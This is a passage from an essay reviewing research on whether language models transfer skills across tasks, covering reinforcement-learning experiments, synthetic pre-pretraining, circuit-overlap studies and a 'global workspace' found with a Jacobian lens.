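Mathematics might be an unusual subject to train on, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program would do without running it). They trained a separate copy of the same model on 3,000 problems from each subject, then tested every copy on all six. They trained each copy until its accuracy levelled off, so that it had time to learn the form of the answers.

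Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on almost anything, but improved appreciably at logic, tables or simulation only after training on that same subject. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers think that the first three subjects are common in pretraining data, so the models already had the knowledge and needed only a little more training to use it. Even in those subjects, training on other subjects mostly improved scores on the easier tests, and scores on competition mathematics and recent programming problems rose much less.

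Training mainly on mathematics can produce narrow gains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared models trained this way with one they had trained on all six subjects. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model with 32 billion parameters, scored 47.5 in competition mathematics, against 34.9 for the six-subject model. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from a list of clues who lives in which house, it scored 0.5 against 45.2. The test gives partial credit, so a score that low may partly reflect badly formed answers. But the puzzles require careful deduction and hardly any knowledge, so one would expect a model this good at mathematics to solve some of them.

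Training on harder problems made transfer worse on some tests. When the smaller model trained mainly on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, its competition mathematics score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on a simple programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1. On Soares's attractor well idea, we would expect harder problems to improve transfer, because they should put more pressure on a network to find a general method. The result comes from one short training run on one model, so it is only weak evidence against his idea.

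*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports from a similar comparison that transfer also depends on which subject a model practises. The paper estimates in advance how much practising one subject will help with others by checking whether the weight changes that would improve the model at that subject point in the same direction as those that would improve it at the others. The theoretical argument for shared routines requires this alignment, which varies a great deal between the subjects in the comparison.

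### Games and simulated worlds

The most striking claim of far transfer comes from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The models practised no mathematics, yet Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, six of them mathematical, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random, so using reinforcement learning was not enough by itself.

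Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the written reasoning, looking for habits that might have carried over. Late in training, the model being trained worked case by case in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions. It calculated an expected value in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. This suggests that a set of methods carried over, each useful for certain kinds of problem.

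However, the large gains came from models that had not yet learned to answer questions well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its makers had already trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points from the same games, and a model that had already learned to reason at length gained 1.4. In an unfamiliar dice game, the original model won 0.2 per cent of its games against one of Google's models. After training on any one of noughts and crosses, poker or negotiation, it won about 98 per cent. But an ordinary instruction-following version of the same model won 97.6 per cent without any of this training. Much of what the models learned from the games was apparently how to take part in a task at all.

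Experiments on agents separate near and far transfer more cleanly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models in one of five simulated environments at a time and tested them in all five. Transfer within an environment was strong. When the larger model trained only on easy purchases in a web shop, its score on difficult ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer between environments was much weaker, as these figures for the larger model show.

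| Trained in | Change there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Question answering with search results | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The negative figure comes mostly from one case. Training in the grid world, where an agent moves about a simple map, cut the larger model's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 10.3. The same training raised the smaller model's score there from 15.3 to 28.4, so the two environments do not inherently conflict. All five environments require an agent to keep a goal in mind, act, and respond to what happens, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected to generalise. But the models seem to have learned mainly how each environment works. They had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might transfer more of what it learns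 between environments.

### When training makes a model worse

Losses like this are common, and average scores tend to hide them. *CFA* (2026) reports on models trained on a single subject, such as navigation or medical questions, and ranks their other abilities from most to least damaged. The worst losses were considerably larger than the average over all ten tests, which is usually the only figure researchers publish. The comparison leaves out methods that barely learned the new subject, because a model that learns nothing new is unlikely to lose other abilities.

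Training on broad data can also make a model worse at other tasks. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent advantage in training on a broad collection of instructions rather than on legal material. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), training on general conversations lowered one small model's score in school mathematics by up to 16.0 points but raised another's by up to 10.9. The results also depended on which parts of the network the researchers adjusted. After training on programming, the first model lost 21.9 points in mathematics when they adjusted all its layers, but 11.3 when they adjusted only some of the layers that move information between words.

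Forgetting is ambiguous evidence about shared structure. If two abilities used entirely separate machinery, training one shouldn't affect the other, so damage suggests that they share something, though perhaps only neurons that they use for unrelated purposes. If there is a common core, training that improves it should usually improve most hard tasks together, and any losses should be limited to things like style and answer format. Losses in school mathematics and web shopping don't fit that prediction well, unless the training didn't affect the core.

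### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

A more basic objection to nearly all the evidence so far is that the models may already have had these abilities before reinforcement learning, because they had been trained on an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning may only have made them use the abilities more often. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe supporting results from other researchers. Some models improved at mathematics after training on a single example, or even with random rewards, which can't teach a model mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) adds that training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model judging the answers, improves mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics does.

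One way to look for new abilities is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If training only brings out abilities that a model already has, the model should succeed more often on the first attempt but solve no problems that it could never solve before. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after training. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, as earlier researchers had found. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar increase on zebra puzzles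 after training that included them.

Even an expansion like this can happen without a new ability. If the original model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. If training makes the successful method ten times as common, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. The researchers also grouped solutions by their basic approach, and found that 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But the original model may already have been able to use some of these approaches, because one that it uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

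Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory in which reinforcement learning changes only the choice between strategies. Let π₀ be the original model's probability of choosing each strategy on a new problem, M the set of strategies that would work on it, and S the set that training on other problems has favoured. In a simplified version of their model, the trained model chooses a strategy that works with probability

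π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Suppose the original model uses exhaustive search 50 per cent of the time, algebra 30 per cent and working backwards 20 per cent, and only working backwards succeeds. If training leaves only algebra and working backwards, in their original proportions, the chance of success rises from 20 per cent to 20/(30 + 20), or 40 per cent. If training leaves only algebra, the chance falls to zero. So the same process can produce both transfer and forgetting, depending on which strategies two tasks share. The theory assumes a shared library of strategies, so it can't show that networks have one, but it explains the mixture of gains and losses better than a single ability that rises or falls.

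If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, then improvement across tasks is weaker evidence for the clustering claim. A model that gets better at programming after practising mathematics may have learned the two separately in pretraining, then learned from the mathematics to take its time and check its work. Both subjects would benefit from that habit without necessarily sharing anything deeper. The most informative test would use a task missing from pretraining, and modern models are certainly pretrained on programming.

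The objection matters less in practice, when someone wants to know what a model could do after a little more training. A hidden ability that any reinforcement learning can bring out needs very little, so developers might bring out abilities they never set out to teach. But this would apply mostly to things the pretraining data already covered well. The results on logic, tables and simulation suggest that for other tasks, a model still needs practice at the task itself.

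### Training on data that is not language

Researchers can avoid this objection by starting with a network that has learned only one thing, or nothing at all. The idea goes back to Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They took GPT-2, which had trained only on text, adjusted less than 0.1 per cent of its weights for tasks such as recognising images and classifying proteins, and froze the rest. This network did about as well as networks trained fully for each task. A network with random frozen weights did worse, scoring 91.7 per cent on handwritten digits, compared with 98.0 for GPT-2. Lu and colleagues suggested that learning language had produced internal structure that could be used for any kind of computation.

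In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the comparison was unfair because the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, was too high for the fully trained networks. With better rates, the fully trained networks beat the frozen one on all four tasks the researchers repeated. On small colour photographs, the frozen network scored 66.3 per cent and a network trained from scratch scored 77.8. Part of the original finding held up, since starting from the language model sometimes helped when all the weights could change. On a version of the photograph task that presents the image one pixel at a time, it raised the score from 62.0 to 67.8 per cent, but it gave no advantage on two of the other tasks.

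More recent experiments test the reverse, whether training on something other than language can prepare a network to learn language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained networks on grids of symbols in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. A small random network set the rule for each grid, so memorising any one rule was useless. The network being trained had to infer the rule from the steps it had already seen. In Chollet's terms, this is closer to training the ability to learn than to training a skill.

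After this first stage of only 164 million tokens, the networks learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast. Their final perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6 per cent lower in the main experiments. Starting instead with ten times as much English text helped less. Most of the benefit came from the layers that move information between tokens. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had similar success with data from formal languages and simple algorithms. Adding 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of such data at the start let models reach the same loss with 55 per cent of the original web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

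This is a very pure case of far transfer, since the grids contain no words, facts or human reasoning. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) investigated what the networks carry over. They mostly used sequences of interleaved brackets, and trained networks with up to 7 billion parameters. Training on the brackets raised the average score on later tests by 0.8 to 1.4 points in networks of three sizes, while the same number of extra steps on ordinary text made almost no difference. Better grammar was not associated with better scores, although earlier researchers had thought that brackets prepare a network for grammar. The useful tasks were those that improved long-range retrieval, the ability to find an item from much earlier in the sequence. This ability resembles the retrieval component in the invented example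 of a shared mechanism, and is far from a complete way of thinking.

Even this benefit may be partly an artefact. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments with cellular automata and at first found a 5.4 per cent improvement. They then changed the scale of the random starting values in part of the network. This alone improved the ordinary network by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage from the automata disappeared. Training on automata had apparently been compensating for a poor starting point. With total computation held fixed, training on any amount of artificial data was no better than training only on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times.

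When the artificial training was added to the usual amount of training, some transfer remained in networks that saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but it was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also found that networks began to forget the artificial task as soon as they started training on language. Their largest network had under a billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw gains in much larger networks, but didn't vary the starting weights. Until someone varies the starting weights in networks that large, the safest reading is that a network can learn a few elementary operations from artificial data, but soon learns the same ones from ordinary text.

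### What developers' choices suggest

The largest experiments in transfer take place inside AI companies, which publish little about them. Suppose a company finds that a new model can break into computer systems, though nobody trained it to. Finding security flaws consists largely of reading code closely and working out how it could fail, which is also how people repair programs. A model with a lot of programming practice would therefore need only near transfer, even though the new ability might look like far transfer. Its pretraining text probably also included many published accounts of attacks. The company could test the effect of each by training one version without the programming practice and another without the accounts of attacks, then comparing how well the two versions break into systems.

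A more indirect clue is that developers spend heavily on training environments for single industries, in which a model practises that industry's work for rewards. Epoch AI counts this spending as possible evidence for a contingent world. It expects developers to be able to continue this way as long as growth and investment pay for it, even if generalisation helps them little.

The experiments with agents suggest why such spending is a weak guide to how much training transfers. In the web shop, direct practice raised the larger model's score by 58 points, while practice on other tasks raised it by about 18 at most. A developer with customers in online retail would pay for the shop environment even though the transfer was considerable. The spending shows that developers don't expect general training to be enough. It would be more informative to know whether each new environment takes less training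 to master than the last, as it should if models carry over an ability to learn.

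## Do different tasks use the same parts of a network?

Transfer experiments show whether training on one task improves performance on another, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Researchers can investigate this by finding the circuit for each task and comparing the circuits.

### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. A model with 2 to 4 billion parameters has about 200 to 1,200 heads and blocks, and well over 200,000 neurons.

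Researchers use activation patching to find the components that matter for a task. They start with two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". They record the network's activity on both, then run the first prompt again while replacing one component's activity with its activity from the second prompt. If this makes the network more likely to predict "is", that component carries information about whether the subject is plural.

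Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so most studies estimate the effects all at once with

effect ≈ (z′ − z) × ∂m/∂z

where z is a component's activity on the first prompt, z′ is its activity on the second, and m measures how strongly the network prefers "are" to "is". A component gets a large score only if its activity differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference. The highest-scoring parts form the circuit.

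The researchers then check that the circuit is enough for the task. They run the first prompt with the circuit working normally and everything outside it set to its activity from the second prompt. If m₁ and m₂ are the whole network's preferences on the two prompts and m_C is the preference with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m_C − m₂) / (m₁ − m₂)

Suppose the preference for "are" is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, a difference of 8. If the circuit alone produces 2.8, it recovers 6.8 of that difference, so its faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 0.85. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on each task in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

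The usual measure of overlap is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, they have an overlap of 20/180, or about 0.11. Researchers can also test whether one task's circuit is enough to do another task, or ablate one task's circuit and measure how much performance on the other task drops.

### Why overlap is hard to interpret

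Two tasks can share parts of a network because both need the same basic support, even if they otherwise work differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits were built from whole heads and blocks, those for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In one model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were blocks of neurons and three were heads, one of which mostly directed attention to the marker at the start of the text. Nearly any task might need components like these.

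Circuits built from single neurons, by contrast, shared almost nothing between tasks, and ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons also varied greatly between examples of the *same* task. Those that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89 per cent for whole components. Since even two additions mostly use different neurons, the lack of overlap between addition and a logic puzzle is weak evidence that the two tasks use separate parts of the network.

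The method of finding circuits also affects the answer. Li and Subramani used two methods, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap one of the methods found between circuits for different tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an average overlap of between 0.30 and 0.66 for variants of a single task. Low overlap between two tasks therefore doesn't prove that the network solves them in different ways, since it may contain several copies of the same mechanism.

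Even when two tasks use the same parts of a network, they may share only the last step, producing the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that a symbolic task and its ordinary English version use some of the same heads. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or only help to produce the answer.

### Parts that serve more than one task

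The clearest early example of reuse avoids some of these problems because the researchers worked out what each part did. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads about three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. The circuits for both tasks detect a repeated word, use the repetition to decide where to look, and copy a word from there. Together the two circuits contain 32 distinct attention heads, 25 of which (78%) belong to both.

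The main difference was that the name task used heads that rule out the repeated name. These heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was too unfocused to help. Adjusting four heads to behave as they did in the name task raised accuracy on colours from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. The heads that copy the answer responded as expected from the circuit for names. This response is stronger evidence than the overlap because it suggests those heads do the same job in both tasks.

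Hanna and colleagues found a weaker resemblance in five newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. These two tasks, and a third about which object is in which box, had an average overlap of 0.27. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, while Hanna and colleagues counted connections and included the blocks of neurons. But 0.27 is well above the later study's median of 0.11 for all pairs of tasks. All three tasks involve finding an item in earlier text.

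*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes extracting a list of numbers, called a function vector, that signals which task a model should do. The vector comes from the model's activity while it works from examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. Adding this vector to the model's activity on an unrelated prompt can make the model give a word's opposite without any instruction to do so. The vector does more than make certain words more likely, so it seems to act as a reference to a procedure stored elsewhere in the network. The same procedure can therefore be used for many prompts. But each task has its own vector, so these experiments don't show whether the procedures have anything in common.

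Reuse across languages is easier to establish. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method involves training a stand-in for the model's blocks of neurons, made of features that are easier to interpret, and tracing how these features affect one another on a given prompt. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active. Features specific to one language were mostly near the input and the output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese when the two languages follow the same grammatical process.

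This sharing is notable because the network could have learned each language separately. However, a sentence and its translation have the same meaning, so the task is largely the same once the network has converted the words. These results are more like the example of red and blue cars than the example of theorems and persuasion.

### Arithmetic: many tricks, widely used

Arithmetic is useful here because researchers know what a general method would look like. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that language models use a collection of numerical cues instead. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a neater account of addition in GPT-J, an older open model. GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, a coil-shaped curve, and combines two numbers by something like a rotation. The two accounts may be compatible, since many neurons that each respond to a range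 of results or a last digit could together approximate a rotation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses more than one method. When it adds 36 and 59, some of its features estimate the size of the answer while others work out the last digit. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Anthropic's researchers found the same feature active in tasks that don't look like addition, such as predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number.

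*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested this more systematically in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar. When the models had to spell out an expression without calculating it, they used a noticeably different circuit. The circuits therefore depend more on the task than on the notation. The paper also compared finding the structure of a sentence with finding which part of a sum to calculate first. Both involve grouping items inside larger groups, as linguists have long pointed out, but neither circuit was much use for the other task.

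The circuit for calculating was also poor at identifying which part to calculate first, which people normally have to do before they can work out the answer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may combine several terms at once, perhaps using the kind of cues that Nikankin and colleagues found. If so, the models skip the step that arithmetic and grammar might have shared.

A network can also adapt parts it learned for one operation to a new one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained small transformers on arithmetic and found that features that had specialised in addition came to be used for subtraction too. In all these results, different notations, subjects or operations share some parts, but many of the parts are narrow rules, as in Hanson's toolbox.

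### The same output from a different structure

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training may not even produce well-shared parts. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the researchers could display every neuron's activity as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The other had the same layout, but the researchers started it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

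The two networks produced nearly identical pictures. The bred network used the same parts to produce the left and right halves, and changing a single weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves did not match until the final layer, and changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with one another.

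As an example from a language model, they report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but wrongly answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese all three times. They conclude that it used different procedures for stationery and for birds. But GPT-3 might have had a single procedure for adding and passed the wrong numbers to it.

The skull is also an unusually weak test of whether training leads to sharing. The trained network had to reproduce one picture at positions it had already seen, so it gained nothing by storing the symmetry only once. A language model is trained on addition in invoices, recipes and physics, so it has much more to gain from a shared routine. Kumar and colleagues accept that other kinds of training might avoid the problem. They also accept that its outward signs can fade as models grow, but warn that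 the fracture could remain underneath. The similar circuits for sums in digits and in words are evidence against the most extreme form of fracture, in which every context has its own arithmetic. The skull does show that a network can perform perfectly with a great deal of needless duplication.

### Looking for the brain's networks

Neuroscientists have found that in most people one set of brain regions handles language. A different set, the multiple-demand network, is active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code. If language models divided their work in a similar way, it would suggest that tasks share more than a single trick but less than a common core.

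AlKhamissi and others looked for a language network in models by selecting the neurons that responded most differently to sentences and to lists of invented words. Turning these neurons off made the models worse at language. Hanna and colleagues doubt that this shows a language network, because the method is likely to select the few neurons in language models that are up to 20 times more active than their neighbours. Disturbing those neurons damages almost everything a model does.

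Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with those for five tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling capital cities. If there were a single language network, the first five circuits should have overlapped heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15, against 0.11 for pairs that mixed the two groups. The groups differed more clearly when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two of the others, but 0.01 to 0.05 across the groups. All these figures are low, so even within a group, each task's circuit lacked most of what the other tasks needed.

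*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, found a clearer pattern. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons and measured how much these overlapped with the neurons selected for other tasks. They also took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model did a second task, replaced their activity with their activity from a version of the second task that had a different answer. The table shows the averages.

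| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain, in points | Accuracy lost in other domains, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains. Similar wording did not explain the result. In GPT-2, which could do most of the language tasks but hardly any of the reasoning tasks, the language tasks formed a separate group, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

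This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of a common core, in which the same neurons are essential to every kind of reasoning. It fits better with routines shared within families of tasks, as in the last row of the storage example. But the families may be looser than the table suggests. Nine of the 20 tasks in mathematics, logic and code are arithmetic, and several of these differ only in using words instead of digits, which raises the domain's average.

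Overlap between domains was also greater than it looks, because an overlap of 3 per cent means that two tasks share about 6 per cent of their selected neurons, while two random selections would share about 0.1 per cent. When Han and colleagues widened the selection to the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. In one of the models, interfering with this larger group lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in the others. The most important neurons are specialised, but many somewhat less important ones serve several domains.

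The study also leaves out the parts of the network where sharing is easiest to find, because Han and colleagues examined only neurons, and only at the last word before the answer. Their comparison would have missed the attention heads that Merullo and colleagues found in two tasks. A model could use the same heads to gather the relevant facts for a physical and a social problem, then use different neurons to reach each answer.

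### Does sharing grow with scale and training?

Some evidence suggests that larger networks share more of their parts between tasks, in which case results from small models would underestimate how unified today's best systems are. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Function vectors also have their strongest effects in the largest models tested.

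In the study by Han and colleagues, overlap between different kinds of reasoning did not consistently rise with model size. It rose from 2.6 to 3.5 per cent between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but fell from 3.2 to 2.9 per cent between the Mistral models with 24 and 123 billion. Larger models may also contain more duplication. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two grading tasks shared about half or more of their components, but the larger models also had several equivalent routes to the same judgement.

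Very few researchers have tracked sharing between tasks through a whole training run. Li and Subramani measured how much different examples of the same task use the same components in OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This overlap peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. The network may have first applied crude methods to everything and later learned more specialised ones. If training steadily replaced special cases with a general method, we would expect the overlap to rise instead. However, the result comes from one small model and concerns sharing within tasks rather than between them.

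A more serious limitation is that nearly all these studies examine how a model produces a single word or number, because researchers' methods work best on such tasks. The common core is supposed to appear in hard tasks, such as designing an experiment or finding a proof, which take today's models thousands of words of reasoning. Two such tasks might use different neurons at almost every step and still follow the same cycle of proposing an idea, testing it and revising it. Comparing which parts each task uses would miss that cycle, and could also miss a common workspace through which separate parts exchange information.

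## Is there a common workspace for reasoning inside language models?

A model can use different neurons for two tasks and still keep the intermediate results of both in the same place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a place in Anthropic's Claude models and finds a small set of representations that several kinds of reasoning depend on.

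The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those that recognise faces or control posture, and they mostly work in parallel and in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. Once information about smoke enters the workspace, for example, a person can mention the smoke, remember the pan on the stove and plan a way out. The theory is meant to explain why people are conscious of so little of what their brains do. Gurnee and colleagues test only whether language models have a structure with the same function, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

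A workspace would make it easier for a network to connect tasks to shared routines. In the storage example, sharing a routine saved space only if connecting each task to it took little space. If the whole network represents France the same way, a routine that looks up capitals can use the result of any routine that identifies countries, without translation.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token of its text. Every layer uses this list as input and adds its output to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a high score is likely to come next.

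Halfway through the network, the list contains a great deal that isn't about the next token. The Jacobian lens estimates which words the list at that stage inclines the model to say, either now or later:

1. Run the model on a text. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the list at layer ℓ would change each number in the final list, at the same token and at every later one. This table of effects is the Jacobian.
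2. Average the table over all the tokens and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

3. To examine the list h_ℓ in a new text, multiply it by the average table and then by W_U:

scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its last step. The tokens with the highest scores are the lens's reading.

Strengthening the representation of France might make "Paris" more likely in a text about travel and "cheese" more likely in a text about food. Averaging over many texts dilutes these effects and leaves mainly a tendency to say "France" itself.

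The lens associates each token in the vocabulary with one direction of activity. The J-space consists of all patterns that combine only a few of these directions, usually up to 25. Without that limit, the J-space would include every possible pattern of activity, because the vocabulary has more tokens than there are numbers in the list describing the model's activity. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in that activity.

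The lens readings make sense only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. Before that they are mostly noise, and after it they predict the next token. In one test, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Within this range, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although Claude wrote only the sentence.

### Changing an unspoken step

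A concept could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one concept for another. If the activity has 5 units in the direction for "spider" and 1 in the direction for "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else the same. Claude normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the swap, it answered 6.

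On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step worked best about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the model apparently used the animal before it had the number. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" includes some of the direction for "8".

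The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than other activity that represents the same concept. They built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value.

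Only part of a multi-step calculation seems to pass through the J-space. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 led to the answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while replacing 42 with 63 led to 70, which is 63 + 7. The network continued the calculation from whichever step the researchers had altered. It also had a representation of "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" led to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering.

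### One concept, several questions

In the experiment most directly relevant to shared structure, the researchers gave Claude prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space the same way each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The researchers repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 made the matching answer the model's top answer, and 101 did so when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Results varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did.

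Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in a way that the lens doesn't detect. The lens can detect at least some numbers, since it found the intermediate results of the longer sum. So the experiment gives good evidence of a shared representation for countries, but much less for the other categories.

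Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if Claude kept separate copies of "France" for different types of question, the swap could have changed at most one answer. This is a little too strong. The researchers made the swap at every token and across a range of layers, so it would also have changed several copies if they all used the same direction. The result does show that the different questions use a common format, which a routine needs to accept results from elsewhere. But the questions about France all involve looking up a fact about a country, so they are much more alike than a proof and a sales pitch.

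### What the model can do without the workspace

Some tasks use the same information without taking it from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that a task depends on it.

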